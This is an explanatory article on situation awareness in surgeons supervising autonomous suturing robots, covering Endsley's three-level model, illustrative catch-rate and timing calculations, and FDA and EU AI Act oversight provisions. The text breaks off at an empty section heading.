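# Situation awareness in people who supervise autonomous robots, and how interfaces support or erode it

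## What situation awareness is and what supervising a robot involves

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of what is happening around them, what it means for their task and what will probably happen next. The idea comes from military flying, where crews valued it as early as the First World War. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have since applied it to air traffic control, power stations, firefighting and medicine.

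Situation awareness is particularly important for someone supervising an autonomous robot. The supervisor has to notice that something is going wrong and work out what it is early enough to stop it, whereas someone steering a machine by hand corrects it continually, often without thinking about it.

### From moving an instrument to watching it move

A surgeon using the familiar kind of surgical robot sits at a console and moves a pair of handles. The instruments inside the patient copy the movement, perhaps at a smaller scale, and the robot makes no decisions. This kind of robot developed from the remote-handling arms that workers used to move nuclear waste. In *Human–Robot Interaction*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan (2016) traced the development from those arms, which a person controlled continuously, to robots under what he called "human supervisory control".

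In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes, while the machine carries out the actions. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists, distinguished a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the surroundings, acting, sensing the result and adjusting, with only a blanket authorisation from the person. In the broad sense, the computer may do no more than translate a command into detailed movements or condense data into a display, with no immediate check on the result.

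A supervisor may be unable to tell which of these is happening, because in both cases they see and act through the computer. This is worrying in surgery, where one robot might measure the tissue again before each stitch and another might carry out a plan made a minute earlier. The two make the same movements as long as the tissue stays still.

The workshop report's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. Most cases require more of the supervisor. In a hypothetical example, a surgeon has removed a diseased length of bowel and has to join the two open ends. She marks on a screen where the stitches should run and sets the spacing. A robot then sews the stitches on its own, using a camera to locate the cut edges. She watches the camera image and a status panel, and can pause the robot, move a planned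 stitch, or take the handles and finish by hand. An assistant at the table holds the bowel steady, and an anaesthetist looks after the patient's breathing and circulation. A gap between stitches can let bowel contents leak into the abdomen, which can kill the patient, and a stitch that catches the opposite wall can narrow or block the passage.

Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps, and the suturing surgeon goes through all of them. She plans where the join should run, instructs the robot with marks on the screen, monitors it and makes small adjustments, intervenes if she must, and learns something for the next patient, such as that the spacing was too wide for thin tissue. Monitoring and adjusting feed into each other within moments, an intervention leads to a new instruction somewhat later, and the lessons reach the planning stage only after a long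 delay. A breakdown from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds a sixth step, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing matters because a surgeon who pauses the robot without knowing what went wrong has no good way of deciding whether to let it go on.

Moving from operating to supervising replaces continuous work, mostly looking and moving, with bursts of activity that are mostly thinking. The supervisor also loses information that came from doing the task herself. A surgeon who sews by hand knows where the next stitch will go, which mode the instrument is in and what it is aiming at, because she controls all three. Once the robot does the sewing, she has to get those facts from somewhere else.

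### Which robots have a supervisor

Whether the surgeon is a supervisor depends on the robot's level of autonomy, meaning how much of the monitoring, planning, choosing and acting it does without a person. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale from 0 to 5, similar to the one for self-driving cars. At level 0 the robot follows the user's commands, and at level 1 it gives some mechanical guidance while the person keeps continuous control, so at both levels the person is an operator. At level 2 the robot carries out a specific task after a person starts it. The paper's example is close to the bowel case: the surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot sews while she monitors and intervenes if needed. At level 3 the robot works out strategies for the task, a person selects or approves one, and the robot can then work without close oversight.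 At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor, much as a trainee operates under a senior surgeon, and at level 5 it needs no human.

A person supervises the robot at levels 2, 3 and 4, overseeing the execution of a task at level 2, a plan at level 3 and a medical judgement at level 4. If the robot in the example also devised the stitching plan and asked the surgeon to approve it, it would move up to level 3. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a home-assistance robot and a surgical robot can pose very different technical and regulatory problems even when both are at level 3.

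### The three levels of awareness

The most widely accepted definition of situation awareness comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who published it in 1988 and developed it into a full model in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (1995). The definition has three levels, each building on the one before. The first is perceiving "the elements in the environment" within a certain span of space and time, the second is comprehending what those elements mean, and the third is projecting their status into the near future.

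"Elements in the environment" is abstract enough to fit a cockpit or a refinery, so someone has to specify the elements for each job. The psychologist Richard Pew made this point in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness* (1994), where he doubted that anyone could define awareness apart from the demands of a specific situation. For the surgeon and the suturing robot, the elements might be the following.

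| Level | What she must know about the robot | What she must know about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Its mode (suturing, paused or under manual control); the point it is aiming at; its confidence, a computed estimate of how reliable its fix on the tissue is; where the needle is now | Fresh blood in the field; movement of the bowel; heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level |
| 2. Comprehension | Whether the target still lies on the line she marked; why the confidence has dropped; whether the robot will stop by itself in this mode or keep sewing | Whether the blood comes from a needle hole or from a vessel that feeds the bowel; whether the movement is ordinary breathing or the assistant's grip slipping; whether the blood pressure fits the bleeding she can see |
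| 3. Projection | Where and when the needle will next enter the tissue; what the robot will do if it loses sight of the edge; how much time she has to stop it | Whether blood will cover the edge before the next stitch; where the tissue will be when the needle arrives; whether the patient can tolerate the time the join still needs |

Most of the danger comes from combinations of items in the two columns. Suppose that halfway round the join some blood seeps over the cut edge. The panel still shows "suturing", and the confidence value falls from 95 to 70 per cent. At level 1, the surgeon sees the blood and the lower number. At level 2, she connects the two and realises that the blood is starting to hide the edge from the camera, so the robot is aiming at a position it measured some time ago. At level 3, she predicts that the next stitch will probably land off the line and leave a gap, because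 the bowel shifts by a few millimetres with each breath. She therefore pauses the robot. A surgeon who had reached only level 1 would have read both facts correctly but let the robot place the stitch.

In *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, an earlier conference version of the theory, Endsley (1994) argued that situation awareness takes far more than knowing many pieces of data. It also depends on the person's goals, because the same reading can matter a great deal for one purpose and not at all for another.

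### Attention, working memory and mental models

Endsley's model relies mainly on three features of the human mind, and the first is attention. A person's goals direct it, so a surgeon who wants evenly spaced stitches looks at the needle. Striking events, such as a sudden spurt of blood, also draw it. A supervisor needs both, because she would miss whatever she wasn't looking for if only her goals guided her, and would spend the operation reacting if only striking events did. Attention is also very limited. Pew cited research in which dividing attention between just two tasks, each no harder than detecting a simple signal, could make people significantly less sensitive or slower.

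The second limit is working memory, the small store in which a person combines new information with what they already know. Pew explained it with a theory that Anthony Sanford and Simon Garrod had devised to describe how people understand text. A person can immediately use the few items in what they called explicit focus. Implicit focus holds a fuller picture of the current situation, and anything that fits this picture is also quick to interpret. Everything else, including earlier events in the same episode and general knowledge, takes considerable effort or a strong cue to recall. A pilot on final approach therefore notices a drift from the glide path immediately and an odd engine noise almost as fast, but has trouble taking in an unrelated radio message just before touchdown. By the same reasoning, a surgeon following the needle should notice a slack thread sooner than she grasps an unrelated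 remark from the anaesthetist.

What is already in memory can also mislead people. Pew gives the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off from Detroit. Air traffic control had interrupted the crew's checklist before they verified the flaps, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. A change of runway, confusion over the taxiway and late weather information then took up their attention, and they never set the flaps. They had also received an alert for windshear, a sudden change in the wind. When the aircraft failed to climb properly, the symptoms resembled windshear, so the crew responded as if that were the cause. According to Pew, the aircraft could have flown even with its flaps in the wrong position if the crew had handled it properly. They noticed the symptoms but misinterpreted them because the recent alert had put windshear uppermost in their minds.

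Mental models let experienced people get round these limits. A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how some system works, which lets them recognise a pattern and expect what usually follows without reasoning it out. Endsley drew here on the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of fire commanders, who rarely weighed up alternative courses of action. Most of the time they worked out what kind of fire they faced, and a suitable response came to mind as they did so.

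A supervising surgeon needs two such models, one of the tissue and one of the robot. Her model of how the bowel bleeds and moves with the patient's breathing comes from years of operations. Her model of the robot may come from a short course and a few dozen cases, and a software update could make part of it wrong. She can therefore probably predict what the tissue will do much better than what the robot will do.

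In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that the supervisor of a complex system cannot follow every event in it, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with every fact available. Their ideal system would supply only the information needed for a particular decision, in the most understandable form. It would also alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or at least show the likely results of each. This is still a fair description of what designers of supervisory displays are trying to build.

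### Why awareness is separate from decision and performance

In Endsley's model, awareness comes before decision, and decision before action. She also distinguished situation awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process of acquiring it. Both distinctions are useful for understanding accidents.

In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, killing everyone aboard. They had mistaken it for a hostile aircraft. Their identification signals were confusing, and they had no direct information about the plane's changes in altitude. Endsley, relying on Klein's account, attributed the error to that mistaken belief rather than to the crew's rule, which was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. On that reading, more training in when to fire would not have corrected the error.

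The surgeon may also understand that the next stitch will miss and still press the wrong pedal, or she may notice nothing and the stitch may hold. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor knew what was going on, which is one reason why awareness is hard to measure and why some researchers dispute the concept. Endsley claimed that awareness is necessary, because even the best-trained people decide wrongly if their picture of the situation is inaccurate or incomplete.

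She expected that requirement to remain under automation, since people would still have to oversee the machines. If anything, she expected it to grow, because operators who no longer work with the information themselves may find it harder to keep track of it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

### What people and robots need to know about each other

Endsley's definition grew out of air traffic control. In it, the person is the only intelligent party, and everything else, including colleagues, is an element in the environment. Jill Drury, Jean Scholtz and Holly Yanco, who studied how people work with robots, found this too coarse and in 2003 divided awareness into five kinds. *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness*, by Drury, Riek and Rackliffe, sets out all five before adapting them to drones.

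The first kind, human-robot awareness, is closest to Endsley's. It is people's understanding of where the robots are, which is which, what they are doing, their status and their surroundings. It includes how certain people are of this. Human-human awareness is the same sort of knowledge about colleagues. In the bowel operation, the surgeon needs to know when her assistant is about to change his grip, because the tissue will move.

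Robot-human awareness is the information a robot has about people's commands, and about any limits they have set that may require it to change course or refuse a command. The suturing robot must register that the surgeon has pressed pause, and it must keep to the boundary she drew around a large blood vessel even if a later instruction would take the needle across it. Robot-robot awareness covers the commands and plans that robots pass to one another, which would matter if a second robot, rather than the assistant, held the bowel. The fifth kind is people's awareness of the overall mission's goals and the moment-to-moment progress towards them, such as knowing that nine of twenty stitches are done with no gaps so far.

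The robot's part in this is small. The definition requires commands and constraints but doesn't cover the state of the person giving them. A robot could meet it fully and carry on stitching while the surgeon is turned away, talking to the anaesthetist.

Drury and colleagues then watched people fly drones, interviewed operators and flew four aircraft of their own, and found that even five kinds of awareness were too few for drones. Part of the problem was that rating awareness only as "good" or "poor" leaves out too much. An operator may know exactly where a drone is relative to the ground but not know that it is about to hit another drone. So the team divided human-robot awareness into finer parts: the aircraft's position relative to the ground, other aircraft and targets; its predicted position; the weather near it; its health, meaning any sign of malfunction; its other settings; the logic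 of its programming; its mission and its progress; and how far the operator can trust it.

This evidence comes from aviation, but much of the list also applies to the operating room. Predicted position corresponds to the path of the next needle pass, and weather roughly corresponds to the patient's body, which changes on its own and can force everyone to stop. The item on logic may be the most useful. Some drones fly back to base when they lose radio contact, and an operator who knows this can guess where an off-course aircraft that has lost contact is going. Similarly, the surgeon needs to know whether her robot will freeze with the needle in the tissue, withdraw it, or finish the stitch from stored data if the camera loses the cut edge.

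Trust, the last item, here means the operator's understanding of how likely it is that the machine will execute a command correctly and that the data it returns are accurate. Sheridan and Hennessy had observed that people act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, regardless of how reliable it is. An operator who doubts a reliable system may spend a lot of time checking its low-level functions. A surgeon who does not trust the confidence value will inspect every stitch herself, which could eventually take longer than sewing by hand.

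How much of the list a person needs depends on their role. Scholtz distinguished five roles: supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic and bystander. Drury and colleagues compared three groups and judged that drone operators needed every component in full. Air traffic controllers needed full awareness of where the drones were and would be, but only partial awareness of their health, logic and missions, and pilots of nearby aircraft needed even less. In the operating room, the anaesthetist can probably do without the needle's exact path, but has to know how long the join will take and whether the surgeon has just stopped it. If the surgeon takes the handles halfway round the join, her role changes from supervisor to operator within seconds, and she needs to know at once where the needle is, how tight the thread is and which stitch the robot left unfinished.

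## How awareness becomes a safety requirement

Saying that a surgeon supervises a robot becomes a safety claim when the manufacturer relies on that supervision. For example, the manufacturer might judge the danger of a misplaced stitch acceptable because the surgeon will stop the needle in time. Supervision is then a risk control, a measure relied on to make a hazard acceptable, and the manufacturer has to show that it works.

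Engineers test a fuse by overloading it. They can test a supervisor similarly, by letting the robot go wrong while she watches and seeing whether she stops it. To judge the result, they need to know how much time she has to stop it and how often she must succeed.

### The time condition

A supervisor prevents harm only if she completes four steps before the fault does its damage. She has to detect that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act:

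*detection time + understanding time + decision time + action time < time from fault to harm*

The action time includes however long the robot takes to stop after she presses the pedal.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the suturing robot loses track of the cut edge and its needle drifts at 2 mm per second towards a blood vessel 10 mm away. The surgeon has 5 seconds before the needle reaches it. The table compares a surgeon who has been following the robot closely with one who has lost track of what it is doing.

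| Step | Surgeon who is following | Surgeon who has lost track |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Understand | 1.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Act | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **4.0 s** | **6.5 s** |
| Distance the needle travels | 8 mm | 13 mm |

The surgeon who is following stops the needle 2 mm short of the vessel. The other stops it 3 mm too late, although she noticed the movement just as quickly. She spent the extra time working out whether the needle was drifting or making a planned move. An alarm would not have saved her patient. Even if it had cut her detection time to zero, she would have needed the full 5 seconds, and the needle would have reached the vessel as it stopped. (Medical alarms have their own standard, IEC 60601-1-8.)

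Designers can increase the time available or reduce the time surgeons need. Halving the needle's speed gives both surgeons 10 seconds, which is enough. Showing the planned path on the camera image might help them understand a strange movement sooner, while a half-second video delay would reduce the margin by half a second. The surgeon can also gain time by projecting, because if she expects a drift, she has done much of the understanding before it begins.

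If the robot cannot safely pause where it is, the surgeon has the harder task of taking over the needle. Studies of takeover suggest that designers should allow separately for the time this takes.

Some faults happen too fast for a supervisor to stop, however aware they are. A needle that lunges at 20 mm per second reaches anything 1 mm away in a twentieth of a second. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides by a deputy office director at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists as a risk of autonomy that the machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

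Response times also vary between surgeons and from day to day, so an average of 4 seconds is not reassuring by itself. If the times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 second, about one response in six would take longer than 5 seconds. The useful figure is the catch rate, which is the share of faults that supervisors stop in time.

### From catch rate to residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the controls have done their work. If every fault that the surgeon misses causes harm, the calculation is short:

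*harm rate = fault rate × (1 − catch rate)*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot has one dangerous fault per 1,000 procedures, or about ten in 10,000. If surgeons catch 90 per cent of these faults, one patient comes to harm. If they catch 40 per cent, six patients do, even though the robot is the same. To make up for the poorer supervision, engineers would have to cut the fault rate to one in 6,000.

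Whether one harm per 10,000 is acceptable depends on what the harm is and on what patients gain from the robot. A gap that needs an extra stitch is minor compared with a leak that nobody discovers until the patient is back on the ward.

The manufacturer also has to measure the catch rate under the conditions that produce the fault. Blood over the cut edge can make the robot lose its target, and it also hides the needle from the surgeon. Tests in a clean, dry field would therefore overestimate the catch rate, perhaps by a lot.

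### From the surgeon's goals to what she needs to know

The calculation shows how much depends on the surgeon's understanding, but not what her display should include. Endsley devised goal-directed task analysis to work this out. Analysts interview experienced practitioners about their goals rather than which buttons they press. The analysts then break the main goal into subgoals, list the decisions each subgoal involves, and identify what the person must perceive, comprehend and project to make each decision. Other practitioners check the result.

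The analysis leaves out the existing equipment and the usual order of work so that it can reveal information people need but no current display provides.

The main goal of the bowel operation is a join that neither leaks nor narrows the passage. One subgoal, that every stitch lands on the marked line, involves at least three decisions.

| Decision | What the surgeon needs to know | When she needs it |
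|---|---|---|
| Should the robot place the next stitch? | Where it is aiming; how old its last measurement of the cut edge is; where the edge will be when the needle arrives | Before the needle touches tissue |
| Should she stop the needle now? | Whether this movement is part of the plan; what lies in its path; how many seconds remain | Within the 5 seconds of the example |
| After a pause, should she let it resume, move the stitch or finish by hand? | Why it lost the edge; whether the cause is still there; which stitch is unfinished and how tight the thread is | Within a minute or so, if the patient is stable |

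The status panel imagined earlier showed the robot's mode and a confidence value. It did not show how old the last measurement was or whether a movement was planned, and the surgeon needs both to tell a drift from a normal stitch. Adding more patient data to the panel would not provide either.

The method is weaker when the robot is new, because nobody has supervised it yet. Surgeons can describe what they need to know about tissue, but they may not know how the tracking software fails. The robot's designers have to supply that information by analyzing faults themselves, and then find out whether surgeons can use it.

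### Writing a requirement that a test can fail

A requirement such as "the display shall keep the surgeon aware of the robot's state" cannot be tested, because it gives no fault, time limit or measure of success. A testable version for the suturing robot, with the same invented numbers, could read as follows.

> In a simulated bowel join, with blood partly covering the cut edge, the needle starts to drift off the marked line at 2 mm per second, 10 mm from a vessel. Surgeons who have completed the standard training, and do not know whether or when a fault will occur, shall stop the needle in less than 5 seconds. The manufacturer shall show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of such surgeons succeed. The surgeons shall pause the robot without cause no more than once per join on average.

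The surgeons must not expect the fault, since anyone waiting for a drift will spot it sooner than someone who has watched fifteen good stitches in a row. The test limits needless pauses because a surgeon who stopped the robot before every stitch would otherwise pass easily, despite being useless as a supervisor. Asking each surgeon afterwards what had gone wrong would also help separate those who understood the fault from those who happened to pause for some other reason.

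Showing a 90 per cent catch rate takes more people than a typical usability test includes. If each surgeon faces one fault, 29 surgeons must succeed without a failure before the manufacturer can claim a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If one fails, the number of surgeons needed rises to 46. The FDA's general human factors guidance of 2016 recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Fifteen is a reasonable number for finding flaws in a design, but even if all 15 stopped the needle, the true catch rate could be as low as 82 per cent. With ten faults in 10,000 procedures, that would mean 1.8 harms instead of one.

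A pass would also cover only this fault, so the manufacturer would need a similar requirement for every other fault it relies on the surgeon to catch.

### What standards bodies and the FDA recommend

No official document discussed here sets a number of seconds or a catch rate. Most are advice, and manufacturers may take another approach if they can justify it.

The document closest to the subject is *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), an 80-page technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC TR 60601-4-1). It guides manufacturers through risk management and usability engineering for equipment with a "degree of autonomy". Clause 5.4.2 covers the operator's situation awareness. The clauses after it cover reaction time, sensory input and response, and whether the operator can detect a malfunction, which together are most of the terms in the time condition. The report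 also discusses how autonomy affects risk management in six examples, including a robot that reshapes bone, a surgical robot that exchanges instruments and an automated defibrillator. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements of its own.

IEC 62366-1 is a full standard for the usability of medical devices in general. A manufacturer that follows it identifies the situations in which a use error could cause harm, designs the interface to prevent those errors, tests early versions, and checks with representative users that the finished interface is safe. The standard governs this process, but the manufacturer chooses its own criteria for success, so the 5 seconds and the 90 per cent would have to come from its own risk analysis. Following the standard is voluntary in itself, though regulators commonly accept it as evidence.

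The US FDA has issued final guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, as Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released* reported. Devices that use this kind of control measure something in the patient's body and adjust the treatment to match, as when a ventilator responds to blood oxygen levels. They raise the same problem of a clinician watching a machine that corrects itself. The FDA probably did not have in mind a suturing robot that follows moving tissue, so the manufacturer of such a robot could borrow from the guidance but could not rely on it alone.

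#### The human factors guidance of May 2026

The FDA's final guidance on human factors is more directly useful, because it helps manufacturers decide whether to submit user test results. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the FDA published it at the end of May, more than three years after the 2022 draft. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explained the flowchart at the centre of the guidance.

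The flowchart first separates new devices from modified ones. The next step depends on critical tasks, broadly those where a mistake or omission could seriously harm someone. Under the draft, a new device with any critical task needed a report that included validation testing, in which representative users try the final design. The FDA has now added a decision point where manufacturers also consider how long people have safely used a similar interface for the same purpose, how complex the interface is, and whether the existing risk controls are adequate.

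A company would have trouble avoiding the tests for a new suturing robot, because stopping a stray needle is a critical task, the robot has little history of use, and the FDA counts devices that people have to monitor as having complex interfaces. Lenz expected FDA reviewers to want the results even when a company believes the guidance lets it omit them.

A manufacturer could still follow all this and learn little about awareness. Suppose its risk analysis lists the critical task as "press the pause pedal". A tester asks each surgeon to pause the robot, everyone does so within a second, and the interface passes. If the task is instead "notice that the needle has left the line and pause the robot", the tester has to stage an unexpected fault, and the result could be very different. The wording of the task determines whether the test covers detecting and understanding, the first two steps of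 the time condition.

The guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the regulation behind it, the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, requires them to verify and validate the design of their devices. Lenz noted that the FDA recommends keeping human factors information on file even when it isn't part of a submission, and suggested that inspectors may start to look at this information more closely.

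#### Surgical robots and autonomy

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots. Its 50 pages cover system stability, latency, the control of instrument motion, visualisation, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training, among other topics (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Several of these affect the time condition. Latency delays the surgeon's view of a fault, and errors in instrument control determine how far the needle can stray before she stops it.

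The draft may change. Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The answer on simulation could matter a great deal here, because it would be unethical to make a needle drift in a patient as a test. Surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

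Agler's slides of August 2026 are the plainest acknowledgement of the problem by an FDA official. They list the out-of-the-loop problem, which they call "loss of situational awareness", among the risks that autonomy can introduce. Agler also warns of automation bias, in which clinicians trust the system over their own judgement even when the system is wrong. Possible mitigations include human factors testing, animal and clinical studies, and validation of the algorithm. Agler added that a device may move into a stricter regulatory class when its manufacturer adds autonomy. The slides are not binding, but a manufacturer that ignored them would risk a difficult first meeting with the agency.

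On 2 and 3 December 2026 the FDA held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote-control functions. One aim, according to the FDA's announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), was to better understand users' experience, to help the agency weigh benefits against risks. The workshop was a discussion and set no rules. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Readers searching for the workshop's materials may need to try "super intelligence" or "SI", which FDA pages may now use for artificial intelligence, following an executive order.

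### What European law requires

European law comes closer to making the supervisor's awareness a legal duty. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce risks first by safe design, then by protective measures such as alarms, and then by safety information and training. The AI Act adds an article on human oversight, which will apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

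The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, from its online edition of the Act. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with suitable interface tools. The oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

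- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override it;
- intervene, or stop it "in a safe state".

The article covers perception and comprehension through its duties on monitoring and interpretation. It covers projection only so far as someone who understands a system's limits can foresee what it will do. It also sets no time limit. A stop button that surgeons always press too late would arguably satisfy the item on stopping, though it would be hard to call that oversight effective. For a suturing robot, even choosing the safe state takes thought, because a needle halfway through the bowel wall may do more damage if it freezes while the patient breathes.

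Lawyers have criticised the duty concerning over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it would be to enforce a requirement to be aware of the bias, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. A surgeon can know that people over-trust machines and still over-trust the one in use at the end of a long list of operations. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published advice on the article containing this duty in its *Human oversight guideline*, but the advice does not bind manufacturers.

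#### When Article 14 applies to medical devices

Article 14 will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it by a year. The same regulation contains two provisions that could narrow its effect:

- Systems already on the market before the 2028 date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, interprets this as covering the type and model, so a manufacturer could go on selling new units of an unchanged robot.
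- The European Commission may limit particular requirements, including those on oversight, where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices into a category where the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly. Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

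The question is still open, however, because the EU is separately revising its device regulations. Parliament's public health committee has approved its position (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that this position includes exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, but the exemptions would still matter. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). A manufacturer planning a robot for 2028 should assume Article 14 will apply and watch the revision.

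### How much credit supervision deserves

Some critics doubt that supervision should count for much in a safety case. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once someone is watching the system.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more specifically that a system becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more capable, because accurate systems earn trust and people who trust automation more are less likely to detect its failures. The essay criticizes Article 14 for not addressing this.

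If that is right, the fault rate and the catch rate are not independent. Suppose a software update halves the suturing robot's faults, from ten to five per 10,000 procedures, but surgeons relax and their catch rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent. The number of harms then rises from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 procedures, even though the robot makes fewer faults. With these numbers, which are also invented, the update reduces harm only if surgeons still catch more than 80 per cent of the remaining faults.

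Practice will not necessarily keep surgeons alert to dangerous faults. A surgeon who does 200 of these operations a year would meet one about once in five years before the update, and about once in ten years after it. Her surgical expertise may not protect her either, and researchers examined that question in a 2026 experiment on surgeons and wrong AI suggestions. European device law also sets a fixed order that puts safe design ahead of anything that depends on the user.

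Supervision should get credit only for the catch rate that a test has established with confidence. Giving it no credit unfairly treats a surgeon who catches 90 per cent of faults like one who catches 40 per cent, and leaves the manufacturer with little reason to build a better display. For the drifting needle, the credited rate would be 82 per cent if 15 out of 15 surgeons caught the fault and 90 per cent if 29 out of 29 did. Supervision would get no credit for faults that cause harm faster than anyone can respond. An update that changed the robot's behaviour or its fault rate would require a new test.

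This seems right in principle, but the tests probably overestimate the supervisor's performance. Volunteers in a simulator know they're being studied, and they haven't sat through several hundred uneventful operations, which is the experience that the critics worry about. The credit should therefore be lower than the test result suggests, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the surgeon alone to prevent a common fault from causing serious injury.

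An automatic limit that stops the needle 3 mm off the line would act after 1.5 seconds of drift, before either surgeon in the example had understood what was happening. If it stopped 95 per cent of the original ten faults, and inattentive surgeons caught only 40 per cent of the rest, there would be 0.3 harms per 10,000 procedures, compared with one for attentive surgeons without the limit. This assumes that surgeons catch the faults the limit misses as often as any others. If the limit relies on the camera that the blood has covered, it will tend to fail when the surgeon cannot see the needle either, and the true figure will be higher.

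## Why supervisors lose track of an autonomous robot

In the earlier example, the surgeon who stopped the needle too late had noticed its movement as quickly as her colleague did, but she took longer to realise what it meant. Other supervisors never see the movement, or they understand it but wrongly predict what will happen next. The remedy depends on which level of awareness failed.

In the best-known count, from aviation, Jones and Endsley (1996) classified pilots' errors of situation awareness and traced 76 per cent of them to perception, according to *Aviation Error percentages in SA from Endsley* (2019), a blog post that quotes the figures. In 35 per cent of all the errors, the information was available but the pilot did not attend to it. In another 8.4 per cent, the pilot took it in and then forgot it. The other perception errors, about a third of all the errors, involved information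 that was missing, hard to make out or misread.

The proportions for robot supervisors could be quite different. People probably also recognise more easily afterwards that they missed something than that they misunderstood it, so the count may understate failures of comprehension.

### Failing to look

People who watch for rare events get worse at it over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. This decline in vigilance impairs perception, level 1 of situation awareness, even in people who are trying. A surgeon watching a robot stitch reliably has much the same task as Mackworth's volunteers, but with far fewer errors to report than they had jumps.

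Complacency also damages perception, but it has more to do with how a person chooses to spend her attention. It means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews the research. Complacency has turned up in simulated industrial monitoring, in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. It tends to be worse when the task is complex and when the automation seldom fails. (Automation bias, described earlier, is a close relative.)

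Even careful supervisors can become complacent. Suppose, as before, that the suturing robot has one dangerous fault per 1,000 procedures and a surgeon does 200 a year. She has an 82 per cent chance of a year without a fault, in which she finds nothing wrong whenever she checks. If the robot had five times as many faults, or one per 200 procedures, she would still have a 37 per cent chance of such a year. A year without a fault feels like strong evidence that the robot is safe, but it is only weak evidence that she has the safer of the two robots.

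Studies of driving disagree on how much people stop looking at the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings were mixed. Some researchers recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, and some found that drivers' mental workload was about the same with partial automation as with manual driving.

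A supervisor can also focus on the wrong thing. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were preoccupied with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. Someone had accidentally switched off the part of the autopilot that held their altitude, and nobody noticed the aircraft descending until it was about to hit the Everglades. Narrowed attention preserves, and may even sharpen, perception of one item at the expense of everything else. A surgeon who stares at a falling confidence value may miss the assistant's hand slipping, and an immersive console that fills her view makes this more likely.

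### Looking without understanding

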